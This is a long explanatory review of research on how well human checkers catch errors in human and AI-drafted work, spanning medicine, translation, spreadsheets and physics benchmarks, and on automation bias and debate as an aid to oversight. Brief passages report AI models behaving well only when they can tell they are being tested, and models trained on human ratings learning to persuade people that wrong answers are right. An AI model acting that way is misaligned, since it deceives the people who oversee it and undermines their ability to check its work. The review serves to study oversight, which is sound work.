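A prevalence of 8% is in the range that physicians have found in practice. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on a study in which radiation oncologists reviewed replies to patients drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4. They judged that 7.1% of the replies could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and that 0.6% carried a risk of death. The most common reason was that the draft did not tell the patient to seek medical care urgently. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

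Lowering the prevalence helps as much as raising the detection rate. If better instructions and more complete inputs cut the share of faulty drafts from 8% to 4%, the same reviewer would pass on 26 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 52. Getting that result from review alone would require raising the detection rate from 35% to 67.5%. This is a practical argument for supervision, since someone who sees only finished drafts can't influence the prevalence. However, people may look less carefully as errors become rarer, which would lower the detection rate.

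The detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, which are pieces of correct work that a checker marks as wrong. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 drafts would catch every error but be useless. If the reviewer instead wrongly marks 5% of the 920 correct drafts, that makes 46 false alarms, more than the 28 real errors caught. If one in ten of those false alarms leads to a change that introduces an error, the reviewer adds about five new errors to the 52 missed ones.

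People sometimes make needless corrections. Panko describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which some students wrote with a grammar checker and others without. The students who used it made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. These were commission errors prompted by the software's false alarms.

### How well people check human work

People missed many errors in review long before AI drafts existed. According to Panko's 2016 overview, people get 95% to 99% of individual actions right when they write, calculate or fill in spreadsheet cells, but they are less reliable at finding errors. When they proofread, they catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. In nine spreadsheet experiments, over 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average.

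Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one of those experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and nobody found them all. Fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest.

In one of Panko's own experiments, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They knew they were looking for errors, and Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83%. The groups found no new errors, so all of the improvement came from pooling what the members had found separately. One group left out an error that a member had already found.

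If each student's chance of finding any given error had been an independent 63%, three students together would have found about 95% of the errors. They found 83%, which suggests that some errors are hard for almost everyone to find. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) supports this. Its participants worked alone, and the researchers calculated, using every possible trio, that three people would have corrected 81% of the errors between them.

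Detection rates are lower still for computer code. Panko's 2007 paper cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which people inspected code with planted errors. Individuals found 23% of the errors, teams of three found 44%, and the best team found 63%. Panko says a single inspector usually finds 20% to 40%, which is why software companies that formally inspect code use teams.

An average is also a poor guide to any one reviewer. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* had 59 highly experienced professionals test a small program using seven methods and found enormous differences between individuals. An organisation that relies on one reviewer does not know whether that reviewer is good unless it measures their performance.

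Journal reviewers do something closer to reviewing an AI-drafted report, because they have to judge an argument as well as its details. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, reports an experiment at a medical journal in which researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

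The researchers also asked some of the reviewers, chosen at random, to sign their reports. Those reviewers found no more weaknesses than the others. The two groups that had to sign averaged 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, compared with 2.1 and 1.9 for the two that did not.

A reviewer's report may not include every flaw the reviewer noticed. A reviewer who has found two serious flaws may see no point in listing a third, and one who notices a weakness may think it too minor to mention. Even so, an editor can act only on what the report contains.

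Training might help reviewers find errors, but probably not by much. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested this in a randomised trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, has since reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the ability to detect errors.

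Everyday checking may be worse than checking in an experiment, where people usually know they are looking for errors. Panko and Ordway asked an online audience of finance professionals how many of their important financial reporting spreadsheets their companies test, and about 16% said nearly all. But by testing, most respondents meant that someone looks the spreadsheet over. Panko knows of no evidence that this substantially reduces errors, and the research on recognising errors suggests that it doesn't reliably catch even the serious ones.

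### Physicians checking AI drafts

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four.

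Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five physicians caught the fourth error.

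Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, at most nine people, sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft edited it but left the error in. A record that a professional edited an AI draft is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child both lacked a warning that the patient needed urgent care, which fits the idea that omissions are hard to catch. They don't prove it, because physicians missed the other errors almost as often. At most seven physicians caught any one of those errors, while five caught the one in the draft about the sick child, and a difference of two people means very little.

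In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The physicians had received no feedback on the errors they missed, and users in a real clinic may not get any either.

The two-thirds figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 physicians and four errors. The researchers also counted any error the physician did not fix as missed, even if the physician noticed the misspelled medication and thought the patient would understand anyway. The patients were fictitious, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained errors, and physicians who see errors less often may catch a smaller share.

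Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. That is plausible, but all the physicians reviewed AI drafts, with no comparison group reviewing drafts by colleagues. They caught about a third of the errors, a higher rate than the journal reviewers and within the usual range for single code inspectors, and both of those groups were checking human work. The experiment is good evidence that qualified people can miss most of the serious errors in an AI draft, but not that they missed them because an AI system wrote it.

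### When review removes most errors

Review can work much better than this. Panko cites figures showing that programmers who test their code in several rounds can cut errors by roughly 95%, from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.3%. No single reading removes that many, and a round of team inspection, in which several people go through every line, typically removes 60% to 80% of the errors.

For professional documents, the most encouraging figures come from dictated medical notes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues reported that the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. O'Kane and colleagues cite this fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference.

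Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

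| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues discuss these figures under the heading of clinician editing and approval, but most of the reduction came from the transcriptionists, who cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then reduced the remainder by about half, which is better than in Biro's experiment but much less than the overall fall suggests.

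The transcriptionists had advantages over someone reviewing an AI-written summary. They could compare the whole text with a complete recording. They had to determine only what the physician had said, not whether the diagnosis was right or what belonged in the note. They also edited such text for a living, and the frequent errors, about seven per 100 words, gave them good reason to stay alert.

Many of the errors were also easy to see. The software wrote "cereal high resolution anoscopy" instead of "serial high resolution anoscopy", and turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". Others were subtle. The software recorded a 17-year-old patient as 70, and a scan that showed an obstruction as showing none. In one prescription, it left out the words that limited a strong painkiller to when the patient was in pain. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician caught that error,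 perhaps because the sentence reads well without those words.

The physicians had dictated the notes, so they should have had a good idea of what the text ought to say. But half the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, and some physicians seem not to have read them at all. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Finding a row of question marks takes no expertise or independent view, so these reviews failed at the first step, which is reading the note.

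Newer AI tools make the reviewer's task harder because they condense a conversation into a note instead of transcribing a dictation. O'Kane and colleagues report that when researchers gave the same consultation to different products, only 35.8% of the statements in the notes were consistent. A reviewer can check a recording to confirm what the patient said, but a clinician still has to judge which parts of the conversation belonged in the note.

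## Whether a reviewer without domain knowledge can catch subtle errors

Most of the checkers in these studies knew their field and still missed many errors. Many people who receive AI drafts don't know the field at all, such as a manager who gets a technical report from a colleague when neither of them is an engineer. The FRC and other regulators ask for competent reviewers, but how much competence a check needs depends on what would reveal the error.

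Suppose a company wants to sue a supplier over faulty machine parts and asks an AI system for a memo on its chances. The office manager, who has no legal training, has to check the memo, which contains four errors.

| What would reveal the error | Error in the memo | Can the office manager catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | The parts arrive in March on page 2 and in May on page 5 | Yes, by reading carefully |
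| A source within reach | A quotation from a court judgment does not appear in the judgment | Yes, by opening the judgment |
| A calculation or test | The listed losses come to £84,000, but the memo claims £94,000 | Yes, by adding them up |
| Knowledge the reader already has | The memo relies on a contract clause that courts usually refuse to enforce in such disputes | Only by luck |

Finding the contradiction, the false quotation and the wrong total mostly takes patience. The unenforceable clause is harder to catch. A contract law textbook might well cover the problem, but the office manager has no reason to open one, because the sentence about the clause reads like every other sentence in the memo.

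A source helps only a reader who can understand it. If the quotation had been genuine, the office manager might have found it in the judgment without noticing that the judge was describing an argument to reject it. Tests have a similar limit because someone has to know which one to run. But a lawyer could tell the office manager to look up whether courts enforce such clauses, which would turn a question of legal knowledge into a search that an outsider might manage.

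If this account is right, people who cannot use the source will correct the errors they can see on the page and leave the rest, however hard they work. Translation is a good way to test this because researchers can withhold the original text, or choose people who can't read it, and then compare the corrected translation with the known meaning.

### Correcting a translation without the original

In *Monolingual post-editing*, Nitzke (2016) studied 12 professional translators and 12 university students with little professional experience, all working from English into German. Each translated two short texts from scratch, corrected machine translations of two more with the English originals, and corrected machine translations of another two without them. All the participants could read English, so in the last task they lacked only the source text.

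Nitzke counted surface errors, such as bad grammar or spelling, separately from content errors, where the German reads well but the information is wrong, missing or added. A reader can spot surface errors without the original.

| Task | Surface errors per text | Content errors per text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Correcting with the English text | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Correcting without the English text | 1.30 | 2.23 |

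When participants corrected translations of fewer than 150 words without the source text, they left about seven times as many content errors as when they had it. Their surface errors did not increase. Experience made no measurable difference to either count, so without the source, veteran translators did about as well as students.

In one of the English texts, Sudan's government included a minister whom the International Criminal Court had charged with crimes against humanity. In one corrected German version, the court had instead invited the government to a ministerial meeting on crimes against humanity. The German sentence is fluent and the event sounds plausible, so a reader would need the English text, or some knowledge of Sudanese politics, to doubt it.

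Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, tested the opposite case, in which people had the source but could not read it. Ten students at the University of Edinburgh, none of whom knew Arabic or Chinese, corrected English machine translations of eight short news stories with the original text alongside. Judges who compared each sentence with a professional translation accepted 35% of the students' sentences from Arabic and 28% of those from Chinese.

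The judges also rejected clumsy English and accepted only 61% and 66% of the sentences by other professional translators, so the fairest comparison is with the professionals' scores rather than with 100%. The students did a little more than half as well as the professionals from Arabic and a little less than half as well from Chinese.

The students had particular trouble with names, numbers and who did what to whom. The software had turned a man called Johndroe into "Strong zhuo", and students could do no better than "Qiang Zhuo". A sports story predicted that a match against Colombia would be the US team's last in the tournament. One student wrote that Colombia and the United States would probably both reach the final, which was wrong but plausible for a sports story.

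Being able to read the source language did not always prevent errors either. One professional translator translated 243 millimetres of rain in two days as 243 centimetres, and some of the students had trouble with the same figure. A meteorologist who knew no Chinese might have questioned a total of nearly two and a half metres.

The students' results varied widely by subject. On one Arabic political story, they scored close to the professionals. On a Chinese story about genetics and heart rhythm, the judges accepted fewer than 20% of the students' sentences, compared with 61% of the professionals'. Koehn took this as a hint that subject knowledge helps, since students could use what they knew of current politics to work out what a garbled sentence meant.

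Schwartz, in *Monolingual post-editing by a domain expert is highly effective for translation triage*, asked a domain expert to correct the English machine translation of a French scientific article. The expert handled 86.7% of the sentences without asking for help from someone who knew French. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and one article, and an expert can get a sentence wrong without seeing a need for help.

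A reviewer who knows the limits of their knowledge can at least send the work to someone else. Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, asked 48 translation students in Finland to correct Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles without seeing the English. The students could mark any sentence they couldn't understand as unintelligible.

In total, the software gave the students a sentence with the wrong meaning about 1,080 times. The students corrected the meaning in 28% of those cases and marked another 29% as unintelligible. In the remaining 43%, they passed on a sentence that still had the wrong meaning, usually after editing it. They also introduced errors in 22% of the sentences they edited whose meaning was already right.

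The errors that nobody fixed left few clues. One article mentioned "a decade and a half", which one of the two translation programs rendered as "quite a decade". Most of the students who saw this version edited the odd phrase, but none guessed that the period was 15 years. In a sentence about how people don't make more or longer calls even when their calls are free, the software dropped several words and left the phrase "even when people are called". The students could see that something was missing later in the sentence, but nobody changed "people are called", because it fitted.

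These experiments used translation software that was far worse than today's, and much of the output was visibly broken. Better software produces fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Masaru Yamada of Kansai University repeated a 2014 experiment with the same text, replacing Google's older statistical system with its newer neural one. The drafts contained fewer errors (lower prevalence), and the students corrected a smaller proportion of them (a lower detection rate), but the final translations still contained fewer errors than before (a lower residual error rate).

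### How much expertise protects

The translation experiments suggest that a reviewer without the source or the right knowledge will miss errors of meaning, but they don't establish that a reviewer who has the knowledge will catch them. Mammograms (breast X-rays) are a harder test of expertise because the reader cannot look up the answer and must interpret the image, which takes years of training.

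*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. They could see a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had planned which suggestions would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

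| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI made a wrong suggestion. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, but they were still wrong in more than half of these cases.

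The inexperienced readers were also the most influenced when the suggested category was too serious. On the researchers' measure of bias, they averaged 4.0 in those cases, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Such errors can send healthy women for further tests.

When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups of radiologists scored about 80%. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on those cases could hardly have told the least experienced from the most experienced. The difference became obvious only when the AI was wrong, which may be rare in daily work.

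The experiment included only five very experienced radiologists and 12 wrong suggestions. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the practice round were wrong, which would be a very poor rate for a clinical tool. The researchers compared how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so the figures don't show how well they would have read the same images alone. Some of the gap exists because the right suggestions helped them.

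In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis of harm in clinics, not as proof. Sánchez also cites a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. These results are compatible because a tool can mislead readers badly when it is wrong and still help overall if it is right often enough.

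In another experiment, experience protected readers from the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI falsely marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

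The tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. A false mark directs an expert to one spot on the scan, where they can look closely and recognise, for example, a normal variation in an artery. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole finding, so it is harder to refute by looking at any one place. The difference could also be due to chance, because each study had so few readers.

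Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared doctors at different stages of radiology training. They gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases, written as text reports without images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw the right estimate for some cases and a wrong one for others. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a period of training in breast imaging.

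The early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimates were right and 45.3% when they were wrong. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. When the AI underestimated the risk in a cancer case, the early-stage residents chose the right next step only 48% of the time, down from 92%.

The early-stage residents probably knew less than that 92% suggests. Given the same correct estimates for the same cancers, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group. They may have recommended the right next step partly because the AI pointed to it. A supervisor who saw only their recommendations would have thought them nearly ready to work alone.

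Classifying a case correctly did not always lead residents to the right decision. In 19.4% of cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS group, they still followed the AI on what to do next. This failure occurs late in the six steps of review, after the reviewer has formed the right view.

The advanced residents appear more resilient than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, but the residents had an easier task. Someone had already described the findings in words, so they needed to know only what those findings implied, and the published BI-RADS standard covers much of that. The errors were also not subtle, since the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. The residents answered online without supervision, so some may have looked things up. Judging text cases like these is closer to checking a draft against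 a source than to reading an image, which may be why two or three more years of training seemed to be enough.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

An experienced reviewer learns where people go wrong. A tired trainee copies last year's figures, and a junior lawyer who hasn't understood a point often writes vaguely about it. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, so some of these warning signs disappear.

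Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They expect AI systems that research the safety of other AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. Reviewers may therefore not look for these mistakes, even if they are easy to fix.

In one example, an AI system builds a test of whether another model would secretly work against its developers, and states the test's purpose in the file name. If the model under test sees the name, it may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name. A reviewer could check every line of the program, find it correct, and never think about the file name.

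Training may make a model's errors harder to catch. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who misses an error may give the answer a high score. Over many rounds, training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves those they don't. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training could make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right without making it better at the task.

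This pressure is weaker where developers can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on a program, because a wrong answer then gets no reward, however convincing it is. It should be strongest for work with no agreed answer, such as judging what a body of evidence means.

It is still unclear how much harder AI errors are to find than human ones. The physicians in Biro's experiment did no worse at finding errors in AI drafts than many reviewers do with human work, but the tasks were too different for a proper comparison.

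### What non-experts can do with help

There is a good case that outsiders can judge more with an AI system's help than alone. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested this in *Should I Share this Translation?* with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants judged whether 20 Spanish machine translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour, deciding on each one first on their own and then with one of four kinds of help. Half of the translations were good enough, and half needed checking by someone bilingual.

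The most effective help was a table of questions about the English text. For each question, the participant saw one answer from the English original and one from the Spanish version, which software had translated back into English. Participants who had the table made the right decision 76.5% of the time, and those who saw only the back-translation did so 71.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

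The participants could not compare English with Spanish, but both methods gave them English answers to compare, so they could notice when two differed. When the software instead highlighted possible errors in the Spanish text, their decisions did not improve significantly, because they didn't understand the highlighted words.

Even the best group was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and participants were generally better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones. A safety check needs the opposite, because a bad translation that looks fine goes to the neighbour, whereas doubting a good one only leads to a second opinion.

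In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked non-experts to answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. The participants did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. They could ask the assistant to explain its answers and compare its reasoning with what they already knew.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to know the whole subject, only who is right on the point where the two disagree. In the earlier example, one system might tell the office manager that the contract clause is enforceable, and the other might produce a court judgment refusing to enforce it, which the office manager could then read.

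In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories they had not read and showed them debates between AI models that had read the stories. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

Those judges could understand the stories but lacked the source text, and the debaters supplied the parts that mattered. The result is weaker evidence about judges who have all the material but can't follow it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote, but results were mixed when the judge had all the material and was less capable.

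Bowkis and colleagues see a similar limit in debate and related methods, which break a difficult question into smaller ones and depend on a person being able to settle each one. Some of the smaller questions may still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how far one experiment bears on a different situation. These methods can still be useful if the smaller questions are easier than the original. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this on tasks that experts can mark reliably and non-experts can't.

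So far, outside help has worked best when it gives the reviewer something to read or compare. The office manager could probably settle a dispute over what a judgment says by reading it, but would find it much harder to find a passage that settles whether the company's case is strong enough to be worth the cost.

### When the AI knows more than the expert

An expert can also perform worse than the AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, whether because they asked the wrong questions or because they didn't accept good answers.

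The same thing can happen to the people who mark the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access and the ability to run calculations, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

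Marking was not straightforward, even with specialists supplying the solutions. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers' marking key allows for the conventions they observed. An independent view is normally a reviewer's best protection, but a reviewer who trusts a mistaken or incomplete one can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

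Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found marking problems on a much larger scale. Physicists re-examined questions from six widely used physics tests. In the three tests built from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 cases originally marked wrong. Only four were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or marking.

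Many of these false alarms came from software rather than experts. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the marking program gave the model no credit. A reviewer with a calculator could have corrected this without knowing any physics.

Specialists also made mistakes. On a 50-question test written by experts in the physics of materials, the auditors had to repair the question or the reference answer in 29 cases and dropped one question. After the repairs, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

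For the tests built from public material, the physicists checked only the questions where markers had rejected all of the model's attempts. That audit could find right answers the markers had rejected but not wrong answers they had accepted, so it doesn't show that the model is generally more reliable than the experts.

Physicists can settle most of these disagreements because someone can redo the calculation. TheoPhysEval also covers only problems with definite answers, which Chandra and colleagues place late in research, after someone has chosen the theory and the question. When an experienced lawyer and an AI system disagree about whether a case is worth bringing, there may be no calculation to redo. The lawyer then has to decide which of them is wrong, using the same judgement that is in doubt.

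## How seeing the AI's answer first changes judgement

A lawyer who disagrees with an AI system about a case has at least formed their own opinion. Often, though, the lawyer reads the AI's memo before thinking about the case and never forms a separate opinion. For example, a lawyer who would have put the chance of winning at 40% after reading only the file may never make that estimate if they first read a memo that puts it at 70%.

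The lawyer now starts from 70%, finds reasons to lower it, and stops at the first figure that seems defensible, perhaps 60%. Psychologists call this anchoring. The memo also narrows the search for alternatives. If it covers three arguments, the lawyer weighs those three and may never look for a fourth, or for a defence that the memo left out. Agreeing is also less work. A lawyer who accepts 70% can sign the memo, but one who prefers 40% has to justify that figure in writing and perhaps defend it to a client who has already seen the higher one.

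In research on older automation, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to work through all the information they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes this argument.

Anchoring can affect even an attentive reviewer. A lawyer can read every line of the memo twice and still end up at 60%, because all that reading starts from the memo's figure and arguments. A complacent lawyer, by contrast, skims the memo and misses something that more reading would have revealed. Telling reviewers to slow down helps with skimming but may do little about anchoring.

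A person who changes an estimate from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI's answer shows automation bias only if the evidence doesn't justify the change. To judge whether it does, researchers need to know how well the person does alone and how good the AI is, but many experiments measure only one of these.

### Physicians who received wrong diagnoses

In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

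Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
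| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the three misleading cases, at about 28 points each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

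The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and recent training in judging AI output, so haste and ignorance of the technology are unlikely to explain the result. The trial had no untrained group, which might have done worse, so it does not show that the training was useless. The same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge with 72 physicians.

Nobody in this study worked without AI, as in Dratsch's mammogram study, so part of the 14-point difference is help that the group shown planted errors didn't get. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, good advice raised scores by about 5 points and the planted errors lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, the errors did no net harm, and the AI just failed to help that group.

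### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI system

People also anchor on what other people tell them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of knowing that an AI system gave it. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark one piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the score, and others read that an AI system had.

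The score of 5 was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. The page listed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
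| Suggested score too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested score too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining unfairness 22% larger, or 0.30 points, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. On its own, the lenient estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a combined analysis of both versions found that the label's effect depended on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

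The effect of the label was small compared with the error that remained under either label. When the score came from a colleague, the teachers' marks were still on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the correct mark, which they could have found by counting to five. This is probably strong anchoring, as Goulas and colleagues describe it, but no group marked the work without a suggested score, so some teachers might have avoided giving a 2 in any case. In their comments, several said they take a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life into account.

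Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation of why a harsh AI score is harder to overrule than a lenient one: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings fit this only partly. They rated the colleague as more able than the AI system whether the score was harsh or lenient, but the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

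The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but little or no effect on other teachers. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, but they are worth following up because a school might well choose its most confident users of technology to check AI marking.

### Experts who give the AI too little weight

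In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists neither followed a good AI system closely nor benefited from it, so anchoring can't be the only effect of seeing an AI's answer. The 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system trained on more than 200,000 X-rays. The system gave a probability for each possible abnormality, and the radiologists gave their own on a slider. For some readings, they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI system did not have. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

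The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to its own on average, but did not improve their average accuracy. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since they spent about 4% longer on a case when they had the predictions. Having the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy.

The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions improved radiologists' judgement when the AI system put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the judgement of those who would have been confident that no abnormality was present.

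Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

**log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)**

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition before seeing the AI's prediction. "AI's evidence" is how many times more likely that prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. A perfect reader would give both full weight (*b* = *d* = 1), but would count only what was new in the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave their own odds a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

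For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by four. If the AI system has detected something the radiologist could not see, the right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights moves only to about 30%. Now suppose the AI system is reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered. Its prediction adds nothing, so the right answer is still 20%, but the radiologist again moves to about 30%. The radiologist therefore gives the AI's prediction too little weight when it adds new information and too much when it adds none.

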